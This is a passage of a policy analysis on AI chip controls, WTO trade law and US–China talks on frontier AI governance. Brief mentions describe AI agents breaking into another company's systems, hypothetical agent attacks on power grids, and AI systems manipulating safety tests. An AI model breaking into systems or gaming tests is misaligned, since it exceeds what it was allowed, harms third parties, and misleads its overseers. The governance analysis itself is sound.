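- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity number, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
- Sellers and buyers keep a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, and auditors make random visits.
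- Manufacturers build in security features, which might reveal a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together.
- The parties withhold chips from states outside the agency's system.

The first three phases would improve existing export controls, so governments could start without deciding on the fourth. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

The plan is more practical because it covers few chips and involves few suppliers. Advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would leave ordinary electronics alone. MIRI's draft, by contrast, also restricts many older chips. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would need only a handful of supplier countries: the United States, Taiwan, the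 Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that these countries would have their own reason to enforce it, since none of them would want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their safety rules and their companies.

New generations of AI chips also arrive quickly. Unlike a stockpile of oil, a stockpile of chips soon falls behind what a country's rivals are buying, so the threat to withhold the next generation remains effective.

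Belfield is less sure about China. Ideally, the agency would include every country with frontier developers, but Belfield thinks a group of American allies is more likely, because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Belfield also defends the agreement as less hostile than current policy because it gives China a way to earn access to chips. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the agency's members will not admit or inspect China, then China cannot earn the certificate even if it complies, and the trade restriction becomes an embargo.

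### What the ozone trade ban achieved

The Montreal Protocol is the main evidence that trade restrictions can bring countries into a treaty. From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties. From January 1993, they also had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties. The ban on goods containing the chemicals covered six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

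Two details of Article 4 would suit an AI treaty. Non-parties could keep trading if the parties found that they fully complied with the limits. A similar exception would help a place like Taiwan, which cannot easily sign treaties. Also, a state that had joined the protocol but rejected the limits on one chemical counted as a non-party for that chemical. Under a similar rule, a state that joined an AI framework convention but refused its protocol on training would be treated as a non-party when buying chips.

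The import ban alone did not bring in the developing world. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties met in London in 1990, even though they had ten extra years to comply and the ban had begun. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's population, made clear that they would join only if they received enough money. The London meeting agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, an article in the Journal of Environment and Development, calls access to the fund a major reason China ratified.

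South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. It also expected the switch to substitutes to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the protocol put its access to the American and European markets at risk.

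The parties did not decide until the following year that a ban on goods made with CFCs was infeasible. So the threat to Korean electronics may have worked partly because nobody yet knew that the parties could not carry it out. An AI treaty might benefit from similar uncertainty, but the countries it targeted could learn from the ozone case that such a threat may be impossible to carry out. Korea also had other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer and signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning the chemicals.

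The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the ban and the fund. It suggests that the fund first brought in India and China, which gave the treaty critical mass, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then made joining the best choice for practically every other country. By September 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had a combined population of about 120 million, and none made or used much of the chemicals.

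Statistical work on other treaties partly supports using trade measures. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015, found that treaties with more trade restrictions later gained more members and more amendments. The link may not be causal, because negotiators may put trade restrictions mainly into treaties on subjects such as ivory or waste, where trade is the problem and exporters already have a reason to join. The study also notes that earlier researchers disagree about whether the trade provisions made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join.

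Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for the tipping point that the theory of trade penalties predicts. They studied the Basel Convention, whose members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members unless they have an equivalent side agreement. Using data on waste trade between countries, they estimated how joining would change the total value of a country's waste trade at different levels of membership. At 50 percent membership, joining would cut that value by about 42 percent, because the new member would lose more partners than it gained. At 70 percent, joining would raise it slightly, and at 90 percent, joining would more than double it.

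A ban on trade with non-members can discourage countries from joining while a treaty is small, because joining means giving up trade with every country still outside. If the founding members included the main chip suppliers, joining might quickly become more attractive than staying out, because outsiders would have few other places to buy chips. That point could be harder to reach for AI services, because if either the United States or China stayed out, a new member might have to give up trade with one of the two largest AI industries.

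The ozone treaty also led to smuggling, which the OECD estimated at about 20,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries could still buy CFCs legally during the extra years they had to phase them out, and anyone could trade recycled supplies, so smugglers diverted shipments or relabelled new CFCs as recycled. Exemptions in a chip agreement would create similar opportunities for smuggling. But chips would be easier to identify than gas in a cylinder if manufacturers and governments adopted the kind of registry Belfield describes.

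### Trade controls without a treaty

Governments already restrict AI trade, but mostly not to bring countries into an agreement. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It relied on help from supplier countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, some of which adopted their own controls. These rules depend on where the buyer is, so China cannot get them lifted by adopting a safety test.

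The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to certification than any other American rule. It would have let 18 allies buy chips almost freely, kept chips from adversaries, and capped sales to most other countries. A capped country could have obtained a higher limit by agreeing to security and export rules with Washington. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

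American policy towards China has also changed with politics. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, then more powerful than anything it could legally sell there, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. These terms had nothing to do with AI safety, and a country deciding whether to join a treaty might wait for a similar offer.

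The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models showed that export controls can cover models as well as hardware. A treaty's members could use the same legal power to stop their developers from serving customers in uncertified countries. But a treaty would require many governments to give up sales at the same time, and for years.

Supply-chain clubs are a possible starting point for that kind of coordination. The United States launched one, Pax Silica, in December 2025, and early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The declaration deals with secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure. The ten countries behind the November 2026 declaration on technology theft and smuggling are another such group. These groups include several of the countries that a Secure Chips Agreement would need, but they do not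 make a country's access to chips depend on how it regulates its developers. If they added that condition, their members would have to accept it too.

### Could outsiders manage without the chips?

The most serious objection is that countries cut off from foreign chips will make their own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that this was years if not decades away for China, and American companies still control far more computing power than Chinese ones. But SMIC's phone chips showed that export controls on chipmaking equipment do not stop all progress, and each new restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to buy domestically.

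Substitutes developed by outsiders would weaken an AI treaty, although they helped the ozone treaty. Substitutes for CFCs did less damage, so countries that developed them after losing access to CFCs were helping to end the ozone problem. A country that cannot buy Nvidia chips and develops its own can train the same dangerous models without the treaty's inspectors, and the members would lose their leverage over it. That is an argument for offering access early, before an outsider has paid for its own factories and has companies that want protection from foreign competition.

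Better algorithms have a similar effect. Belfield's plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing vast numbers of the newest chips, and Belfield admits that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train across many scattered sites. The compute needed for a given capability is falling rapidly, so an outsider could eventually match today's models with older hardware. It would still trail members that had both the better algorithms and the newer chips. The threat may therefore remain useful against governments that want to lead but lose its value against those that would settle for a dangerous model a few years late.

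### Models that cross borders as files

A country outside the treaty doesn't have to train a model if it can download one. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. If a certified country lets its companies publish their most capable models, it gives uncertified countries much of what the chip ban withholds. To prevent this, members would have to limit which models their own developers can publish. Trager and colleagues propose letting regulators control the export and copying of licensed models, but such a rule would be unpopular with researchers and businesses that depend on open models.

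An import ban would be just as hard to enforce. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes a strong model for free, a small company in a certified country can download it without customs officials noticing. The ban would still have some effect on large companies, which have auditors and lawyers and would not want to build a product on software they cannot legally use. It would do less to reduce the foreign developer's income, because the model was free.

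These weaknesses matter more for some dangers than others. A chip ban can slow an outsider that wants to train a system more capable than any yet published, which is the main worry of people who fear superintelligence. It does little to stop criminals from misusing a model that is already on thousands of computers.

### Resentment and the case for paying

Belfield expects critics to compare the Secure Chips Agreement to the NPT, which many states consider unfair because it lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when Belfield wrote, might object to a certificate designed by their suppliers. The AI Diffusion Rule drew similar complaints even from friendly governments.

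Certification is easier to defend than a fixed list of allies, because any country can in principle pass the audit. Trager and colleagues also want countries without frontier developers on the IAIO's board, and would have the organisation share safe AI technology. But the board might also reserve seats for the most advanced AI countries to keep them in, as the IAEA's board does for countries advanced in nuclear technology. If the countries that sell the chips also write the standards, outsiders will suspect that the standards protect those countries' own companies. Some might challenge the bans at the WTO, although Trager and colleagues think WTO rules would permit the bans.

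Payments from the ozone fund brought in large countries that the trade ban had not. An AI treaty could similarly pay for regulators, as the IAIO's monitoring service would in effect do, and guarantee certified countries a supply of chips or access to computing power. Chipmakers would lose little from such a guarantee, since they want to sell, but governments would have to give up the right to refuse a certified country for unrelated political reasons.

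Threatening to withhold chips from China would add little pressure, because the United States has restricted their export since 2022. The remaining leverage is an offer to relax those controls in return for inspections and limits on training. That offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve and whenever Washington relaxes the controls in return for something else.

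## Would trade restrictions on non-parties be lawful?

Suppose the parties to an AI treaty stop exporting advanced AI chips to all non-parties and forbid their own companies to buy AI services from them. A non-party that belongs to the WTO could challenge both bans before a panel.

In December 2022, China challenged similar restrictions, American controls on chip exports, by asking the United States for consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. China has amended its complaint three times, but no panel has heard it. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of those controls "a surprisingly close call".

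### Which rules would the bans break?

A party that sells chips to other parties but refuses the same chips to a non-party appears to break the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT. It also appears to break Article XI, which forbids export prohibitions and restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges, and expressly covers restrictions imposed through export licences.

Jaffe found no ruling that applied either article to export controls imposed for security reasons. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. GATT members voted 17 to 1 for the United States on the basis of the security exception, and did not decide whether the licensing would otherwise have broken Article I. Jaffe also sees an argument that "export licences" in Article XI means only licences for sharing out a quota. That could help the United States, which requires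 licences for many chips, but it would hardly help a treaty that banned exports outright, because a ban is a prohibition in the ordinary sense.

The parties also could not defend the ban just by saying that their treaty requires it. Under WTO guidance that Jaffe cites, members should notify the WTO of trade restrictions they adopt under other treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention, and name a WTO provision that justifies each one.

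The ban on AI services would come under the GATS. Its most-favoured-nation rule covers nearly all services, even in sectors a member never promised to open, unless the member listed an exemption in advance. A party that buys AI services from other parties but not from a non-party would break this rule. If that party had promised market access for computer services, the reasoning in the American gambling case suggests that a total ban would break that promise too. But the GATS has no counterpart to the GATT's ban on export restrictions, so refusing to rent computing power to a non-party would probably be easier to defend than refusing to ship it chips.

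### Is an AI model a good or a service?

The doubt about whether the rules for goods or services apply mainly concerns model weights that a customer downloads. WTO members have discussed the status of downloaded software since 1998 without settling it. The United States has tended to favour the stricter GATT rules for goods, while the European Union has treated such downloads as services.

The GATT, which covers goods, and the GATS, which covers services, both forbid discrimination between foreign countries. Whether model weights are goods or services therefore mostly affects how many rules a ban on imports from non-parties would break. If weights are goods, the ban would also break GATT Article XI, which forbids import bans whatever the importing country has promised. If they are services, whether the ban also breaks market access rules depends on each country's commitments.

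Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, because there are no specific agreements on it. They assume that it does, citing a 2009 ruling in which the Appellate Body read China's promise on distributing sound recordings to include distribution over the internet. Their assumption seems sound, since a government could otherwise escape its promises whenever companies found a new way to deliver a product.

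### The argument that the bans would pass

In an appendix to their certification plan, Trager and colleagues argue that controls on AI products and inputs are at first sight compatible with trade law, based on the general exceptions, the security exception and the TBT Agreement. This is too generous, because the general and security exceptions are defences that the treaty's parties would have to establish after a panel had found a breach.

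To qualify for the general exceptions, the bans would have to be necessary to protect human life. Trager and colleagues expect them to qualify as long as they are effective, because protecting life is such an important interest and the controls would follow internationally agreed standards. Their argument is fairly persuasive for chips, since a country without them would struggle to train the largest models. It is less persuasive for services, because buying a translation service, for example, from a non-party endangers nobody directly. A ban on services would protect life mainly by putting pressure on the non-party's government, and the parties would need evidence that the pressure works.

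A non-party could also propose a milder alternative, for example that the parties buy from any developer whose model passes the treaty's tests. The parties could answer that they cannot trust tests in a country that does not admit inspectors, but that answer would fail if the country offered to admit them.

The chapeau of the general exceptions, which forbids arbitrary discrimination, would pose a similar problem. In 1998 the Appellate Body considered an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. It accepted the ban's aim but not the way the United States applied it. American officials had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had negotiated seriously with some of those countries but not others. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and seriously tried to negotiate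 with the remaining countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

An AI treaty that refused chips to all non-parties, no matter how well they regulated their developers, would resemble the first version of the shrimp ban. The parties would be much safer legally if they exempted non-parties with equally good oversight, as the Montreal Protocol did for countries that met its limits without joining. Panels still examine such defences closely. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in which a panel rejected an American claim that public morals justified discriminatory clean-energy tax credits.

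The appendix is weakest where it relies on the TBT Agreement. That agreement adds duties for governments that set product requirements, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of the GATT. A ban that depends on whether a country has joined a treaty is also hard to call a product requirement. The argument would work better for a rule that AI products from every country must meet the new organisation's standards, because the TBT Agreement favours requirements based on international standards. Even then, the organisation would have to be open to all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat the rules of a dolphin protection agreement as an international standard because countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

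### What the security exception covers

Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV bis of the GATS is very similar, but refers to services for a military establishment instead of trade in arms and military supplies.

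The United States has long maintained that only the country using the exception can judge whether it applies. USTR's *United States* (2021), a submission on the US steel duties, argues that members did not give up this right when they joined the WTO.

After the conflict between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and later argued that a WTO panel had no power to review a security measure. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel to rule on the question disagreed. It held that each member decides whether its action is necessary and, in general, what its essential security interests are, but that a panel decides objectively whether one of the three circumstances exists. The member must also act in good faith, and its measure must be plausibly connected to the interest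 it claims to protect.

The panel found support in the records of the 1947 negotiations. Members of the American delegation had disagreed about whether each country should be able to interpret the whole exception for itself, which is the position the United States now defends. Those who opposed this because they feared abuse won an internal vote. An American delegate then told other governments that an exception for any measure relating to security would "permit anything under the sun".

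Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, point out that Article XXI limits when a member may act but not the means, which can include export bans. Once a panel accepted that a circumstance listed in the article existed, the parties to an AI treaty would not have to show that no milder measure was available, whereas the general exceptions would require this.

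### When is there an emergency?

The 2019 panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The situation must affect defence, military or law-and-order interests, so ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting. Russia met the test easily because the UN General Assembly had recognised its situation with Ukraine as involving armed conflict.

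Later panels applied the same test with mixed results:

| Case | Situation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, intellectual property (2020) | Breakdown in relations with Qatar | An emergency, but it did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster |
| United States, steel and aluminium (2022) | Concerns that included excess capacity in world production | No emergency |
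| United States, origin labels (2022) | China's actions in Hong Kong | Not serious enough to be an emergency |

In the steel cases, the United States had imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium but exempted some countries. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained, and the same three people decided all four cases (Raja, 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*). In China's case, the panel discussed statements from the G7 and the OECD that excess capacity was a serious concern, but it did not find that the duties were imposed during an emergency (WTO, 2022). Parties to an AI treaty should therefore not expect world leaders' declarations of concern to be enough to establish an emergency.

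The panel on Hong Kong labels set a particularly high bar for what counts as an emergency. Jaffe quotes it as describing a situation of the utmost gravity that amounts to a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other international actors.

This weakens an earlier, more optimistic analysis of AI sanctions. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021) argued that the security exception would cover sanctions against governments that use AI to violate basic rights or threaten national security, if the situation was serious enough. Its main example of a situation that would probably qualify was Hong Kong. The following year, the panel that considered Hong Kong found that the situation there did not qualify, although it was judging a labelling rule.

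The emergency test fits a preventive AI treaty poorly. The treaty's parties would restrict trade to prevent a disaster, whereas Article XXI covers action taken while an emergency exists. The parties would have a good case if AI agents from a non-party had attacked power grids abroad and its government refused to stop them. They would have a fairly good case if states were threatening to bomb each other's data centres. But their ban would cover all non-parties, including countries that have no frontier developers and are friendly with every party, and it is hard to see how relations with those countries could be near breakdown.

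Supporters of the treaty might reply that the race to build superintelligence is itself a crisis that engulfs every state. The 2019 panel's phrase "heightened tension or crisis" leaves some room for this argument. But a panel that accepted it would have to explain why climate change or a pandemic could not justify the same treatment, and would probably worry about opening the exception to almost any global problem.

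### The military supply route

Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to defend its chip controls under the second circumstance, trade that supplies a military establishment. This circumstance does not require an emergency. Jaffe discusses a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda that considers how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive it is, and whether the restricting country is involved in military tension. Reuters has reported that Chinese military bodies obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban, which suggests that such chips are likely to reach a military. But no panel has ruled on this part of Article XXI, so its scope is unknown.

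This route would suit an AI treaty's chip ban if the non-party had a large military AI programme. It would be much less suitable if the parties were worried about a civilian company losing control of its own model, since those chips would not be going to an army. It would hardly cover the ban on buying AI services, because a hospital that subscribes to a foreign chatbot is not supplying a military. The parties might therefore be able to defend the chip ban on security grounds but have to defend the services ban as necessary to protect life.

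The United States wants to end this uncertainty through an official interpretation of the exception. Under its March 2026 proposal, reproduced in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only note that a government had invoked the exception. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024, but also said that a country harmed by a security measure could seek compensation through a "non-violation" complaint, which claims lost trade benefits without alleging a breach. The 2026 text does not mention this remedy.

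If members accepted the American proposal, the parties to an AI treaty could restrict trade with outsiders without proving an emergency. Outsiders could also call their retaliation a security measure, and no panel would examine either side's claim.

### A decision of the UN Security Council

Article XXI also permits a member to act "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security, and the GATS has the same rule. The UN Security Council can create such an obligation by finding a threat to the peace and ordering all UN members to restrict trade. Article 103 of the Charter puts that duty above duties in other treaties. With such an order, the parties would have a much stronger defence than the emergency test gives them.

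The Council can require every state to control certain exports, as well as impose embargoes on particular countries. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 did this for exports that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could cover AI chips. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The parties therefore could not use this route against any of those five, or against a country that one of them chose to protect.

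*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that the UN Charter already obliges governments to protect fundamental rights, so sanctions against abusive uses of AI might be exempt from trade law even without a Security Council decision. No WTO panel had considered that reading when the chapter appeared. Most panels would probably hesitate to accept it, because a government could then exempt nearly any sanction from trade law by giving it a human rights purpose.

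### What happens when two treaties conflict

If no exception applied, the parties might argue that the AI treaty, as the newer agreement, overrides their WTO duties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers successive treaties on the same subject, two states that have joined both treaties follow the later one in their relations with each other. If one of them has joined only the earlier treaty, that treaty governs between them. If Japan joined the AI treaty and India did not, the WTO agreements would still govern Japan's chip exports to India.

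The AI treaty might nonetheless affect how a panel reads those agreements. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must consider other rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties". In 2006 the panel in *EC–Biotech*, a dispute over Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops, took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. Europe had relied on the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, but the United States had not joined it, so the panel did not have to consider it.

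A treaty that restricts trade with WTO members outside it could not pass that test, because the test requires every WTO member to have joined. But the *EC–Biotech* panel also said that other treaties can help show what words in the WTO agreements mean, and the Appellate Body had already used environmental treaties in this way in the shrimp case. An AI treaty with a hundred parties could at least be evidence that many governments consider the danger serious and that the chip ban is not ordinary protectionism.

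Negotiators can also specify which treaty prevails in a conflict. The 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gave priority to trade obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the Basel Convention and the treaty on endangered species, but a party choosing between equally effective measures had to pick the one that conflicted least with NAFTA. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, has a similar clause. If governments added a frontier AI treaty to such lists, nobody could challenge its chip ban under those trade agreements, but WTO members could still challenge it under the WTO agreements.

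A priority clause in the AI treaty would bind only the treaty's parties. It could still be useful if the parties cut off chips to a member for breaking the rules and that member complained. If negotiators cannot agree on priority, they may adopt wording that everyone accepts but that leaves the question open. The Cartagena Protocol's preamble, for example, states that the protocol does not change its parties' existing rights and duties, but also that it is not subordinate to other agreements.

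### A waiver, as for diamonds

WTO members can remove the legal doubt by granting a waiver, which suspends a trade rule for a stated purpose. The closest precedent is the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme governments set up because rebel groups in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone were funding wars with rough diamonds. Since 2003, each participating government has had to control its diamond trade and certify every shipment. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The scheme closely resembles jurisdictional certification for AI, and it rests on a political agreement rather than a treaty.

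The UN Security Council endorsed the Kimberley scheme in January 2003 but did not order states to join it, so participants could not clearly rely on the UN Charter exception. In May 2003 the WTO granted a waiver to eleven members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone. The European Union took part in the scheme but was not among the eleven. The waiver covered the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule and its rules on import and export restrictions. It was backdated to January and ran until the end of 2006, and members have extended it several times. Its stated purpose was legal certainty, and the decision expressly did not settle whether the diamond ban would have been lawful without it.

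To get a waiver for AI, the parties would first apply to the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods for the chip ban and to its Council for Trade in Services for the services ban. Each council has up to 90 days to consider a request before reporting to the full membership. The WTO's founding agreement allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and requires three-quarters of members (125 of 166) to approve them, though in practice members look for consensus. A waiver must have an end date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

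A waiver would be harder to get for AI because the countries the ban would hurt could block it. Few governments had an interest in defending trade in diamonds from war zones, and the main producing and trading countries were already in the scheme, but a large country outside an AI treaty would have strong reason to object. Waivers can also be slow even when the need is urgent. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products, but members did not agree until June 2022, and then only on a much narrower text about vaccines.

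A waiver would be more plausible if the United States and China had both joined the treaty and the remaining non-parties had few AI companies. The parties could improve their chances by limiting the request to the most advanced chips and promising to supply any country that met the safety standards. They could also demand a vote, though that would break with WTO practice and anger members who rely on consensus to protect themselves. But by the time a waiver was easy to get, the parties would have fewer countries left to influence. In the early years, when trade pressure would matter most, they would probably have to rely on the exceptions.

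### Does legality matter if a ruling can be blocked?

The United States appealed the January 2026 ruling on its clean-energy tax credits within four weeks, according to South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). USTR said the ruling underscored American doubts about the WTO's ability to regulate trade. The appeal keeps the ruling from taking effect, and if the United States joined an AI treaty, it could block a ruling against the chip ban in the same way.

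Other likely parties could not do this as easily. The European Union, Japan and China have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint against a European or Japanese chip ban could end in a binding decision. The ban would depend heavily on Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment, who cannot be replaced. If the treaty's legal defence were weak, it might lose their cooperation even if Washington ignored the ruling.

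A country that cannot get a ruling can retaliate without one. In December 2024 China answered new American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Jaffe recounts. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate against governments that block rulings by appealing them. Winning or avoiding a case would not protect an AI treaty's parties from such measures.

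The parties could greatly reduce the legal risk by selling chips to any country that meets the treaty's standards, whether or not it joins. But a country could then get the chips without paying into the treaty's budget or committing to stay within the limits. This exemption would suit the treaty better if non-parties had to accept the same inspections as members and renew their approval regularly.

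## Who has to join for an agreement to work?

A treaty to prevent superintelligence needs to include every state that could build it, while a treaty against cyberattacks by AI agents could work with far fewer. American and Chinese companies have most of the world's AI compute, but other countries have most of the customers and several of the irreplaceable chip suppliers.

Negotiators could start with the United States and China alone, with a coalition that leaves both out, or with a body open to every state. Governments tried all three in 2026, but none of the results limits what a developer may train.

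### The United States and China alone

In a two-member treaty, each government has to monitor and negotiate with only one other. If both required advance notice of any training run above 10^27 FLOP, the rule would cover nearly every developer able to attempt one. It would not cover developers in France or the Gulf, or the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies that could supply them. The two governments could bring those countries in later by selling chips and models only to states that accept the rule, but those states would be joining a treaty they had no part in writing.

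Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Dialogue covers more than systems far beyond human ability.

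The governments did not define an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what should trigger a call about AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

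Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though both companies are American, whereas under Chan's it might have said nothing. Triolo also points out that before governments could share such information, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

### What the two sides say they agreed in Shenzhen

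Before the November meeting, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a small step towards the common tests that most treaty drafts need. After the meeting, Bessent emphasised military use instead, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

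The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the talks. By late November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

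This commitment covers many more military decisions than the presidents' 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but unlike that one, it is not in writing. It concerns how armies use AI, which several of the proposed treaties exempt, and does not address how companies develop it, so a frontier AI treaty would still have to start almost from the beginning.

Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that after the summit Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. But in Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Trump may mean that he would accept similar rules in each country but no international body to enforce them. That would rule out MIRI's agency and the IAIO, though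 perhaps not an agreement to recognise each other's tests.

### Why neither accepts a limit yet

The main obstacle is that neither the US nor China trusts the other to keep a promise to slow down. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who chaired the Financial Action Task Force's Risk Group, considers perfect verification impossible. Wagman would instead aim to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that both sides prefer to comply. Inspections work the same way in Gan's model.

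Wagman proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs in advance instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. The signs might include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in a developer's use of compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work.

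This should be easier to accept than a limit that applies today, because each government can hope that the signs never appear. But somebody still has to observe them. Satellites and electricity records could show unusual growth in compute, but the share of research that AI does is visible only inside the company. A government that refused inspectors could report that nothing had changed. The proposal leaves the two sides less to agree on now, but detecting most of the warning signs would require the same access as verifying a training limit.

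American officials also see their country's lead as protection. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, a mutual limit would mean giving up a defence, even if China kept to it. Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

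China's government has been just as unenthusiastic about a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for one, which he said would eventually require China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. But Amodei had also urged Washington to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress, so the reply does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits. The day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

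Equal limits might still be unattractive to China. A freeze at today's level would leave American companies with about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, so Beijing would probably want some relief from chip controls in return. The United States would then have to give up part of its lead for a promise it could not fully check.

### AI talks beside tariff and chip talks

Bessent and He Lifeng, who prepared the September agreement in about eight hours of talks in New York, also deal with trade. The leaders' meetings have combined the two subjects:

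| Meeting | AI | Trade and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Dialogue and incident channel | A Board of Trade for mutual tariff cuts began work |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No tariff cuts announced; new American chip controls three days earlier |
| Miami, December | Outcome still open | Probable decisions on tariff cuts and the tariff truce |

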